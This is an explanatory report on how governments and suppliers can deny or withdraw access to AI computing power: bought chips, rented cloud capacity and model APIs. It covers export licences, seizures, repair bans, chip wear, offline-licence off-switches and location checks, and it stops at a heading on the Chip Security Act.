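# Revoking access to sold AI chips, rented cloud computing and model APIs

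## What does it mean to deny or withdraw access to computing power?

Companies build and run AI models on accelerators, processors designed for the arithmetic that such models need. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best known. Training a model is a very large calculation over data, often run on thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. It produces a set of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model on suitable hardware. A developer that needs computing power can buy accelerators, rent them over the internet, or pay to use a model that another company has trained and keeps running. Governments and suppliers sometimes want to deny particular users access because of sanctions, military rivalry, fraud or dangerous use. How far they can do so depends heavily on which of these three options the user has chosen.

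Denying access means refusing it before a transaction, while withdrawing or revoking access means ending it afterward. A supplier can deny access simply by not supplying, and the user then gets nothing from that supplier. Withdrawal is harder because the supplier can end the use only if it can still reach whatever the user is using. By then, the user has also had some computing power and may have something to keep. Some ordinary decisions are close to the boundary between denial and withdrawal. A cloud company that declines to renew a contract denies access for the next term but withdraws nothing from the current one. A chip maker that refuses to sell its newest product to a previous customer denies access to the new chips, while the old ones keep running.

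### Buying, renting, or calling a model

A hypothetical firm outside the United States wants the computing power of 1,000 accelerators. This is a realistic order, though small compared with those of the leading developers. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips remotely through a data center in Indonesia. Tan judges this enough to adapt an existing top-tier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

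If the firm buys chips, the seller runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check to verify who the firm is and who owns or controls it. Depending on the chip and the destination, the seller may also need an export licence, which is government permission to send the chip abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, grants or denies these licences. If BIS denies an application, its *§ 750.6 Denial of license applications* requires it to write to the applicant within five days of the decision, giving its grounds and any changes that would let it reconsider.

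*§ 750.8 Revocation or suspension of licenses* (1996) allows BIS to revise, suspend or revoke any licence it has granted, without notice. BIS can stop a shipment at any stage, and if the goods are already on their way, it can order them returned or unloaded at any port of call. Legally this is a withdrawal, because BIS takes back a permission, but it amounts to a denial of computing power for the buyer, who has not yet run anything on the chips.

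Once the chips arrive, the firm has physical possession of them. It installs them in its own building, on its own power supply and network, and can start a job without asking anyone. Legal duties continue. A reexport, which BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016) defines as sending an item under US export rules from one foreign country to another, may need its own licence, so the firm could break US law by selling 400 of its chips across a border without one. The chips would still work just as well for the new owner. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that once chips leave the exporter's direct control, their holders can resell them or build them into larger clusters, and nobody can easily track or reclaim the diverted computing power.

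Suppose instead that the firm rents its 1,000 accelerators from a cloud provider. In this kind of cloud computing, called infrastructure as a service, the customer uses the chips over the internet. The firm receives credentials and the right to run its own programs on the provider's machines for an agreed time. It uploads code and data and can download the results, including the weights of any model it trains, but the accelerators stay in the provider's building. The agreed time can be long. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing power now under construction in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years.

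Rented computing power usually runs on chips that someone has bought. The Blackwell chips in the Indonesian data center have already been sold, so they are beyond the direct control of Nvidia and the US government. The data center's operator can cut off INF Tech's access, but the US government can do so only by getting the operator to act.

In the last case, the firm handles no accelerators. It opens an account with a model provider and uses a model API, an interface through which a customer sends requests to a model on the provider's machines and receives answers. The provider keeps the model's weights. It also keeps the chips, unless it rents them from a cloud company, in which case the firm is two steps away from the hardware. The firm's access doesn't correspond neatly to 1,000 accelerators, because the firm pays for requests and the provider decides which machines process them. The firm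 holds only the answers and whatever it has built from them.

### Who can exclude whom

Much of the policy interest in AI chips rests on the claim that computing power is "excludable", the economist's term for a good that someone can keep others from using. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue for it roughly as follows. To run a calculation on an AI chip, a person must either possess the chip or rent time from someone who does. Whoever possesses the chip configures the network that carries instructions to it, and so decides whose instructions reach it. The crudest way to exclude others is to unplug the network or the power. Computing power is also "rival", meaning that capacity occupied by one user is unavailable to others. Data and published algorithms are different, since anyone who has downloaded a copy can make more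 at almost no cost.

Sastry and colleagues rate the excludability of computing power as high and that of a trained model as medium. The medium rating is probably best read as an average of two very different situations. A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only API access can exclude users about as well as a cloud company can. If someone publishes or steals the weights, excluding users becomes nearly impossible.

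But the power to exclude others from a chip belongs to whoever possesses it, so it passes to the buyer on delivery. Once the firm has the 1,000 accelerators, it can keep the seller from using them, and the seller can no longer keep them from the firm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also calls computing power excludable, but on the grounds that export controls and licensing can restrict access to advanced chips. Those measures can deny the firm another 1,000 chips but can't withdraw access to the 1,000 it already has. People who agree that computing power is excludable may therefore have in mind powers that belong to different parties at different times.

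*America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), a commentary from the US research institute RAND, argues that chips the United States sells are "gone forever", whereas a cloud company keeps its chips and can shut off access at any stage. It adds that every rental renewal is a chance to negotiate, while owners replace their chips only every three to four years. The point about shutting off access seems right, but the point about renewals depends on the contract. A customer with one of the seven-year reservations that Tan mentions negotiates less often than a buyer who replaces chips every four years.

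### Chips and cloud access compared

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment submitted to BIS, set the two kinds of control side by side:

| Control over | Physical chips | Cloud access |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Yes for the first destination; no direct control over where the chips go next | Yes; the provider can restrict access by geography or jurisdiction, given good enough checks on end users |
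| End user | Limited to the first sale | Possible; the provider can keep verifying identity through KYC and refuse those who fail |
| End use | None after the sale | Possible; the provider sees how much computing a customer uses, which indicates the scale of a project |
| Changing or halting use later | None after export | High; the provider can adjust or restrict access in real time |

Heim and Egan use footnotes to qualify the "none" entries. A government that detects a violation can still punish it, for instance with sanctions. Punishment may well deter future buyers, but it does not by itself stop a chip that is already running. Chip makers might also build controls into the hardware, such as offline licences (signed, expiring permissions that a chip would need to keep working at full performance), though Heim and Egan described hardware controls in general as a matter of ongoing research.

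The cloud column is worded too confidently, because most of it describes what a provider could do if its checks worked. A cloud provider can repeat its KYC checks during a contract. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip seller's check screens the purchaser before export and cannot serve as ongoing monitoring. But Tan lists several ways around a cloud provider's checks: shell companies can hide the real owner, virtual private networks can hide where a customer is, and a customer can spread one large job over several data centers. Ansari notes that a customer whom one provider turns away can also split the work among others.

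Evidence about end use is the weakest. A bill shows how many chip-hours a customer used but little about their purpose. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power draw and network traffic when customers cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would identify training but not show whether the finished model will be used to price insurance or pick targets.

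The comparison also concerns what suppliers can do, not what the law requires of them. When Heim and Egan wrote, US export rules did not stop Chinese firms from renting controlled chips. BIS narrowed this gap in November 2026 by requiring a licence for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

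Heim and Egan left out model APIs. An API provider should be able to see how customers use its service better than a cloud provider can, since each request passes through its own model. According to Tan, cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although they have the technical means to do so.

### Measuring a cut-off

"Can access be withdrawn?" is too coarse a question for comparing these cases. Five measures make it more exact.

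- Who holds the switch: the party that can stop the use by its own act, without the user's cooperation. For bought chips this is the firm itself, for rented ones the cloud provider, and for an API the model provider (or the cloud company underneath it). A government often holds no switch of its own, only legal power over someone who does.
- Time to cut-off: the time between the decision to withdraw access and the moment when use stops.
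- Precision is the degree to which a cut-off stops the intended user or use and spares everyone else. Closing one account is precise. Blocking a whole country because one military laboratory there rents chips is not.
- Retained benefit: what the user still has after losing access, such as trained weights or saved answers.
- Whether access can be restored, and how fast. This matters most when the supplier has cut off the wrong customer. A provider can reopen an account, but it cannot give back a missed deadline.

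A simple formula combines the time to cut-off with the time that it takes to notice a problem. Let T be the period for which the user intends to use the computing power, d the time until someone detects the breach, and c the time to cut-off, all in days. If the breach starts on the first day and the user works at a steady rate, then

share of intended use denied = max(0, 1 − (d + c)/T)

Suppose the firm rents its 1,000 accelerators for a forbidden project of 100 days. The provider finds out after 30 days and needs one more day to stop the machines. By then the firm has used 31,000 of its planned 100,000 chip-days, so the cut-off denies it 1 − 31/100, or 69%, of the intended use. The formula doesn't include time for deliberation between detection and decision. If lawyers argue over the evidence for two weeks, the firm gets 14 more days of use and the share denied falls to 55%.

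In this example, faster switching hardly helps. Cutting c from a day to an hour raises the share denied from 69% to about 70%, while halving the detection time to 15 days raises it to 84%. The length of the project matters just as much. A 20-day job would finish before anyone noticed it, so the share denied would be zero. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. For a nine-month run, the same 31-day delay would leave 89% of the use to deny.

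For bought chips, T can be years long. Epoch AI looked at five modern chip designs and found a median of 3.9 years between a design's release and the last frontier model trained on it. If nobody can switch off or seize the firm's chips, c is longer than T and the share denied is zero. If the firm bought its chips at release and a government managed to seize them two years later, the firm would still lose about half of those 3.9 years, so even a very slow remedy can have some effect against an owner. Denying access before the sale makes d and c both zero and the share denied 100%, at least with that supplier.

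The formula measures use, which can differ greatly from the value of what the user gained. A training run that stops on day 31 may leave the firm with a partly trained model worth much less than 31% of a finished one. The user can also gain more than their share of use suggests. Someone who wants the answer to a single dangerous question may get it from an API in the first minute of a month's subscription, and closing the account an hour later denies more than 99% of the intended use but prevents none of the harm. Similarly, if the firm needed only 20 days to adapt an existing model and downloaded the weights on day 21, a cut-off on day 31 still scores 69%.

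## What can still be done about a chip after it is sold?

An ordinary AI accelerator has no feature that lets its maker or a government switch it off remotely. They can still punish people who deal in the chip, seize it if it comes within reach, or refuse to repair it and wait for it to wear out. Members of the US Congress have proposed location checks for exported chips in bills such as the Chip Security Act.

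### What US law still forbids

Several of the ten general prohibitions in US export rules, listed in BIS's *Part 736*, cover in-country transfers as well as reexports. In an in-country transfer, the chip stays in the same foreign country but goes to a new user or is put to a new use. If the firm that bought 1,000 accelerators knowingly hands 400 of them to a restricted military user in the same city, it may need a licence, just as it would for a sale abroad.

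Revoking the export licence stops future shipments but does little about chips that have already arrived. If BIS revokes the licence after 600 of 1,000 licensed chips have arrived, those 600 were exported lawfully, and the revocation alone doesn't appear to make it illegal to run them.

Chips that were exported unlawfully are subject to tighter legal restrictions. BIS's General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from buying, selling, financing, storing, transporting, using or servicing an item if they know that an export violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. No licence exception applies. The prohibition covers each successive holder who knows about the violation. A technician who knowingly repairs a smuggled chip breaks the rule, and so does a data center operator who knowingly runs one.

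BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warns companies in the United States and abroad that merely using Huawei's Ascend AI chips may bring fines, loss of export privileges or imprisonment. Huawei is a Chinese company and no American firm sold these chips, but BIS considers it likely that their design or production relied on US technology and lacked a licence that US law required. The agency promised not to pursue people who obtain a chip solely to analyse it. Publishing the warning probably made it harder for a company to claim ignorance, which matters because General Prohibition Ten depends on what the company knew.

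A ban on use works only on people who have something to lose by breaking it. A data center operator in Malaysia that needs American banks, software and future chips will probably obey. A military laboratory in China that already has its smuggled chips has much less reason to obey.

BIS can penalize disobedience by cutting off future supply. A denial order takes away a named person's export privileges and can also forbid others from making certain transfers involving that person, even within a single country. Suppliers need a licence to send US items to anyone on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties under special restrictions. Neither measure stops installed chips from working, so a firm that planned to double its cluster next year loses much more than one that already has all the chips it wants, which loses mainly parts and upgrades.

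BIS treated future sales and installed chips differently in May 2026. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or certain other countries, even if the company itself was elsewhere. In January 2025, BIS moved most of this requirement into a new worldwide licensing rule, and four months later it announced that it would not enforce that rule. Sellers then asked whether they still needed a licence to supply, for example, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm. BIS said that they did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31.

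The same document says that, "until further notice", "bona fide operators" of data centers need not stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of advanced chips because of the guidance. General Prohibition Ten covers all four activities, which suggests why BIS included the passage. Some sellers had probably supplied Chinese subsidiaries without a licence during the year of confusion, and a data center that knew this could have broken the law by leaving its machines on. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) points out that BIS neither defined "bona fide operators" nor said when further notice might come. BIS could presumably withdraw the assurance with another one-page document, but it would still depend on the operators to switch the chips off.

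### Seizing chips

Seizure ends an owner's use of chips, but only where courts, police or customs can physically reach them, which in practice mostly means before they leave the country. According to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The defendants included one person from Nvidia and two from the American server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors counted 74 servers that had reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. If each server held eight accelerators, a common number, about 590 chips reached China and 450 did not.

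The known losses grew as the investigation went on. Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* covered what appears to be an earlier stage of the same case in May, reporting that investigators had seized 50 servers. Prosecutors said "more than 10" had gone to Hong Kong, but did not yet know whether these had continued to mainland China.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a much larger alleged diversion. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men with sending servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025, some ten months before the charges.

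The defendants allegedly hid this with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas set out for inspectors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* adds that the compliance team at Super Micro, which made the real servers, counted 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025. If all of these were dummies replacing eight-chip machines, nearly 17,000 accelerators were already gone. In December 2025, just before a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded one defendant and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers.

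So far the authorities have charged people and frozen money, but there is no sign that any of these prosecutions has taken computing power away from the buyers. By December 2026 one of the three defendants had pleaded guilty and agreed to testify if asked, another had pleaded not guilty, and the third was still at large in Taiwan. EconoTimes mentions two frozen bank accounts but no recovered servers. In October 2026 the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced another arrest, again over servers that had allegedly already gone to China through third countries with false paperwork.

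### Withholding repair, parts and software

A chip maker can also stop servicing chips it has sold. Nvidia usually replaces a chip that fails under warranty, which normally lasts three years, but it cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China. A chip keeps working after it loses its warranty, so the owner loses the use of it only if it fails and nobody else can fix it.

In China, companies other than Nvidia repair its chips. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, found around a dozen small companies that repair H100s, A100s and other Nvidia chips, many of them smuggled. One said it repaired up to 500 chips a month and tested them in a room that holds 256 servers. It charged about $1,400 to $2,800 per chip. Another said it could repair 200 a month, and charged about 10% of the original selling price. Their work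 includes diagnosing faults in circuit boards and memory, replacing broken parts and repairing fans. Chinese law does not forbid any of this, though the repairers would speak only anonymously.

Withholding spare parts takes effect when a part breaks and the owner has no substitute. Owners can delay this by salvaging parts from dead machines, and much of what breaks isn't the accelerator. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracked 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a model from 2017, through a year of operation without vendor support. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a restart or similar recovery. The other eight required new hardware: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. A ban on accelerator parts would therefore have blocked one repair. A dead CPU can stop every accelerator in its server from working, but CPUs and network cards are harder to withhold because they are ordinary goods with many sellers.

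*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's own AI clusters, with many of the failures requiring vendor repair. A cluster with similar failure rates and no access to vendor repair could fare much worse than the V100 cluster did.

Software is probably the weakest of these means of control over an ordinary chip. If the supplier stops providing new firmware (low-level software stored on the hardware) and drivers (programs through which the operating system controls the chip), the copies already on the machine keep working. The owner loses later fixes for bugs and security holes, which matters as soon as someone finds a serious one. The owner may also be unable to run new AI software that requires a newer driver, but this can take months or years to become a problem, and longer if the owner stays with older software. Driver files are also far easier to smuggle than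 servers.

An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and technical support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The repair trade in Shenzhen makes this hard to believe as a general claim, and Nvidia has an obvious interest in making smuggled chips sound useless. The claim may be more accurate for the newest and largest systems, where customers might need Nvidia's engineers to get thousands of chips working together.

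### Wear

A repair ban's effect on an owner depends on how many chips fail permanently. Published failure rates vary widely, largely because they count different things. One well-known figure is 9% a year, which SpaceDaily attributed in December 2025 to a Meta study of its Llama model. At that rate, an owner who started with 10,000 chips and could not repair any would have about 7,500 left after three years (10,000 × 0.91³).

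This probably overstates permanent losses. The 9% seems to come from a 54-day training run on up to 16,384 H100s, in which Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions (*From Detection to Recovery*, 2026). Counting every interruption would give 17% per GPU per year, so the 9% presumably covers only those that Meta attributed to GPUs. But a chip may be fine even if its job was interrupted. *Leto* (2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that first need a reset, repair or replacement. At ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs, and some of the others may have needed only a reset.

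Newer data from Meta point to a lower rate. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Of 678 interruptions, 214 came from faults in the GPU itself, mostly in its memory. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the annual rate per GPU is

(2.3/1,000) × 365 × (214/678) ÷ 8 ≈ 3.3%

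Another 122 interruptions came from devices on PCIe, the connection between components inside a server, and some of those devices were GPUs. Including all of them would raise the rate to 5.2%. Both rates count interruptions, so the share of chips that die is probably smaller. The V100 cluster's rate, which counts actual replacements, was 0.8% in a year, or one GPU out of 128. That rate is based on a single failure, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

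Other estimates of how long chips last are much lower. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that computing hardware depreciates by 30% a year. It bases this on a study of Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory whose 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke found from the same machine's survival curves that over 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled positions survived for three years. That figure covers the most favorable part of the machine, while the average in *GATE* includes GPUs that failed unusually early. Replacement GPUs installed in Titan in 2017 lasted longer.

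Titan ran from 2012 to 2019, so neither reading is strong evidence about current chips. A production study cited in *Leto* found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU in H100s as in A100s, although newer chips are also better at containing such errors without going out of service. *From Detection to Recovery* recorded 17 failures of all kinds in 55 days on 504 B200s, which are newer still. That is about 22% per GPU per year, fairly close to the 17% for all interruptions in Meta's older run.

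The rates matter a good deal over several years. Starting from 10,000 chips, with no repairs at all:

| Annual loss | Basis | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | GPU replacements in *DumpsterCluster* | 9,800 | 9,600 |
| 3.3% | GPU faults in Salpekar and colleagues | 9,000 | 8,500 |
| 5.2% | The same, with all PCIe faults | 8,500 | 7,700 |
| 9% | Meta's Llama figure in SpaceDaily | 7,500 | 6,200 |
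| 30% | Depreciation in *GATE* | 3,400 | 1,700 |

The 3.3% rate seems the best available for a large modern fleet, and it is more likely to overstate permanent loss than to understate it. If the owner plans to use the chips for 3.9 years, as Epoch AI's median suggests, wear at 3.3% a year would remove about 6% of the intended use, and wear at 9% a year would remove about 16%.

Independent repair reduces even this. At a 3.3% failure rate, about 330 chips in a fleet of 10,000 would fail in the first year. The larger of the two Shenzhen firms could repair that many in less than a month, for less than $1 million at its prices. However, industry sources in China told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which implies far more failures than Meta's data do. That estimate may be skewed because repairers mostly see chips that broke, but it's also plausible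 that heavily used smuggled chips fail more often than Meta's.

### Obsolescence

Estimates of a chip's useful life combine physical failure with the arrival of better chips. Nvidia defends an industry estimate of four to six years, while critics quoted by SpaceDaily, including the investor Michael Burry, put it at two or three. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, allows for three to seven years.

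The longer figures look right for how long chips physically last. Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, uses its GPUs intensively for five to six years and then more lightly for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Goedecke cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

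The short estimates make more sense for owners who can upgrade. By Goedecke's rough comparison, Nvidia's later B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work, so an owner with plenty of money but limited electricity would throw the A100s out. An owner who can't buy newer chips because of export controls would keep them and use 2.5 times as much electricity as B100s would for the same work.

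Whether this amounts to losing access depends on what the owner wants to do. On the same figures, 10,000 A100s do the work of 2,000 newer chips, so a developer using them to train the largest models has 80% less computing power than a rival with 10,000 new ones. That loss is much larger than the loss from wear, and it comes entirely from denying new sales. Epoch AI found that modern chip designs stopped being used for frontier training between 2.3 and 4.5 years after release. Across all notable models, including smaller ones, at least one design remained in use for 6.5 years. Running a finished model can take much less computing power. The second-hand V100s in *DumpsterCluster*, at about $60 each, were enough to serve a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

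## Can chips be built so that they can be switched off later?

A chip maker could build accelerators that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. Researchers have published several designs, and most use an offline licence, a signed permission that expires. The licence is called offline because the chip itself needs no internet connection; its owner can obtain the licence on another computer and transfer it to the chip.

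### How an offline licence works

An offline licence depends on a pair of matching numbers, called keys. The issuer, which could be the chip maker, a regulator or a group of governments, keeps a private key secret and signs licences with it. Each chip contains the public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed version of the exchange. For the hypothetical firm with 1,000 accelerators, it would go roughly as follows:

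1. A chip powers on with its usage counter at zero, so it can't yet do any useful work.
2. The chip generates a long random number, called a nonce. The firm sends this to the issuer.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
4. The chip checks the signature against its public key and checks that the nonce matches. Each nonce is new, so the firm can't reuse an old licence or borrow one from another chip.
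5. If both checks succeed, the chip adds a set allowance to its counter, then subtracts one for each operation it performs.
6. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops until a new licence arrives.

Some designs slow the chip down instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND in which a GPU without a valid licence would fall to 1% of its performance, so 1,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of ten licensed ones. RAND likened this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that Intel uses to control access to features of its processors.

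To withdraw access, the issuer declines to sign the next licence. Petrie prefers this to an "off" signal because nobody can reliably get a signal to a chip in an unknown place if its owner has disconnected or shielded it. However, after the issuer decides to cut the firm off, the chips can keep running until the current allowance runs out. This lasts at most one licence period, assuming the issuer hasn't signed several licences in advance.

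The time to cut-off c in the formula for the share of intended use denied, 1 − (d + c)/T, is therefore at most one licence period. Suppose the firm starts a forbidden 100-day project and the issuer finds out after 30 days. With 7-day licences, the firm gets at most 37 days of use and loses at least 63% of what it intended. This is close to the 69% in the earlier example, where a cloud provider stopped the machines within a day. With 90-day licences, the chips could run until day 120, so the firm could finish the project. If the decision to cut the firm off came halfway through a licence, the firm would lose about 67% with 7-day licences and 25% with 90-day licences.

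The choice matters less for longer projects. In the worst case, again with 30 days to detection, the shares denied are:

| Intended use | 7-day licence | 90-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 63% | 0% |
| Nine months, about the longest sensible training run | 86% | 56% |
| 3.9 years, Epoch AI's median for frontier training | 97% | 92% |

If an owner plans to use the chips for years, even a 90-day licence would be far better than the present situation, in which the owner usually loses none of that use.

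Short licence periods are harder on honest customers. If the issuer's systems failed for ten days, every chip on a 7-day licence would stop, compared with only about 11% of chips on 90-day licences if renewal dates were spread evenly. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

Petrie's counter measures operations rather than days, so a "7-day" licence would hold enough operations for seven days at full speed. The firm could make it last two weeks by running its chips at half speed, but it would get no extra computing. The counter also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a smuggler who unplugged the firm's servers and shipped them abroad would need new licences on arrival. But a nonce doesn't show where a chip is, so an issuer that still trusted the firm's account might well sign them.

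### The main designs and how mature they are

Petrie's design would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would control an essential function, such as part of the addition logic or the routing of data, and would need its own licence. Someone trying to unlock the chip would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the functions beside them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

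Petrie mainly considers a private group with about $1 billion and a lot of hardware expertise that secretly tries to unlock 10,000 or more chips. Defending against a government that holds the chips and works on them openly is a more ambitious goal, and it matters most for export controls on China. Engineers have built compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers, but the combined off-switch exists only as a paper design, supported by transistor counts and an analysis of possible attacks.

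Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would instead concentrate control in one additional processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor. Besides switching the chip off, it could, for example, count how much computing a training run used or produce evidence about which data went into it. If it detected a physical intrusion, it could permanently disable the chip. Ansari considers a single enclosure easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published figures for how much it would slow the chip. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early ones to compromise on security and think that strong physical protection could take several years.

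A region lock combines a switch with a location check, so the chip loses some or all of its functions if nobody can verify where it is. This would remove most of the detection time, because the licence would lapse without anyone first discovering the smuggling. For a 100-day project on smuggled chips with 7-day licences, the share denied would rise from 63% to 93% even in the worst case. But a faulty check would also stop chips that had never moved.

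Another group of proposals would limit the connections between chips. Training a very large model normally requires many chips to exchange data quickly. One proposal would allow fast links within a pre-approved group of chips and restrict communication with any other chip to less than 1 gigabyte per second. This would permanently limit what buyers can assemble, but it would not let anyone withdraw access later. It may also be becoming less effective, since according to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include fixed groups of chips and offline licences in their plan for a worldwide "pause button" on AI training. They concede that some of their mechanisms, especially those that modify hardware,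 are not ready to deploy.

Ansari rated these ideas in April 2026 on a four-point scale. The top rating is "currently deployable". A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and there is no clear way to build a "speculative" one.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks in software | Near-term | A demonstration on H100s |
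| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D | A paper design; some component circuits |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | A paper design; open-source parts that it could use |
| Remote disablement, including region locks | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically | Proposals |
| Connection limits inside the chip | Speculative | Fast links between chips, without the limit |

Politics lowers the rating for remote disablement because many governments would refuse to depend on chips that another government could turn off. The technical ratings look about right. The H100 already has some of the necessary features, including keys fused into the chip at manufacture and a start-up process that verifies its firmware. But Nvidia built these to protect customers' data, and resisting an owner with physical access to the chip and plenty of time is much harder.

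### Chips that buyers already have

Off-switches would do little about chips already in use. The public key and counters in Petrie's design are physical circuits, which nobody can add to a finished chip.

Firmware is a partial exception. Petrie has also proposed a firmware off-switch that would use security hardware already present in some chips. It could arrive sooner but would be more vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks. The owner of a delivered chip would have to install it, and an owner who expects to lose access has good reason to keep the old firmware, which the maker has signed and which still works. Makers can design chips to reject older versions, but this protection generally starts only once the newer version is installed. An update could therefore reach cooperative owners, perhaps as a condition of buying more chips, but would miss most smuggled chips.

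Chips that can be switched off would take years to replace those already in use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, such chips would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Accelerators sold in 2026 would then be about six to eight years old. Few would still be training frontier models, but many would probably be running models that had already been trained.

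### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is much closer to practical use than any off-switch, but it doesn't disable anything by itself. In the formula, it shortens the detection time d and doesn't change the time to cut-off c.

The leading method for checking a chip's location uses timing. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random challenge, which the chip signs with its own key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip must be within 600 km. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since network congestion can also delay replies from a nearby chip.

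The think tank IAPS estimated in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only location verification system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. IAPS considers it much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration on Nvidia H100s.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is more cautious. CSET's researchers also prefer timing-based checks, but with physical inspections to follow up leads. They call the cost feasible but "non-trivial". They expect the system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warn that its shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. They recommend that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

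If a check shows that 400 of the firm's 1,000 chips have left the country, those 400 keep working. The check is useful mostly for stopping the next shipment. In the $2.5 billion case described earlier, a check that flagged the first missing machines within days might have stopped some of the later deliveries. It would also have been harder to fool than the inspectors were, because a dummy server with a genuine serial-number sticker can't sign a challenge.

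Nvidia already offers something similar, its Fleet Intelligence software, which it announced in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centers (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling. On November 30, 2026, the company made such software compulsory for emerging cloud providers outside the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be.

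A smuggler can leave the software off. Nvidia would then know that a chip had stopped reporting, which is a reason to investigate the customer, but it would not know where the chip had gone.

### The Chip Security Act

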